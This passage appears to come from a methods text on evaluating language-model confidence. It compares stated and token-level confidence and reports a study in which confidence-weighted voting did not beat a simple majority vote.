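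An evaluator can choose the method that fits the intended use. Stated confidence suits a chatbot because its users see only its text. Token confidence may suit an automated filter. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a system with access to log-probabilities can use them to decide which answers to accept.

With this design, the evaluator usually shouldn't remove the effect of accuracy, because a user benefits from a model that is right more often. However, the result applies only to that use.

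The evaluator also has to test the decision itself, since a score can have a high AUROC without improving the decisions based on it. Althoubi tried seven ways of using confidence to weight votes among eight sampled answers, on eight models and five question sets. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a simple majority vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and simple votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, so even an informative score could rarely change the result.
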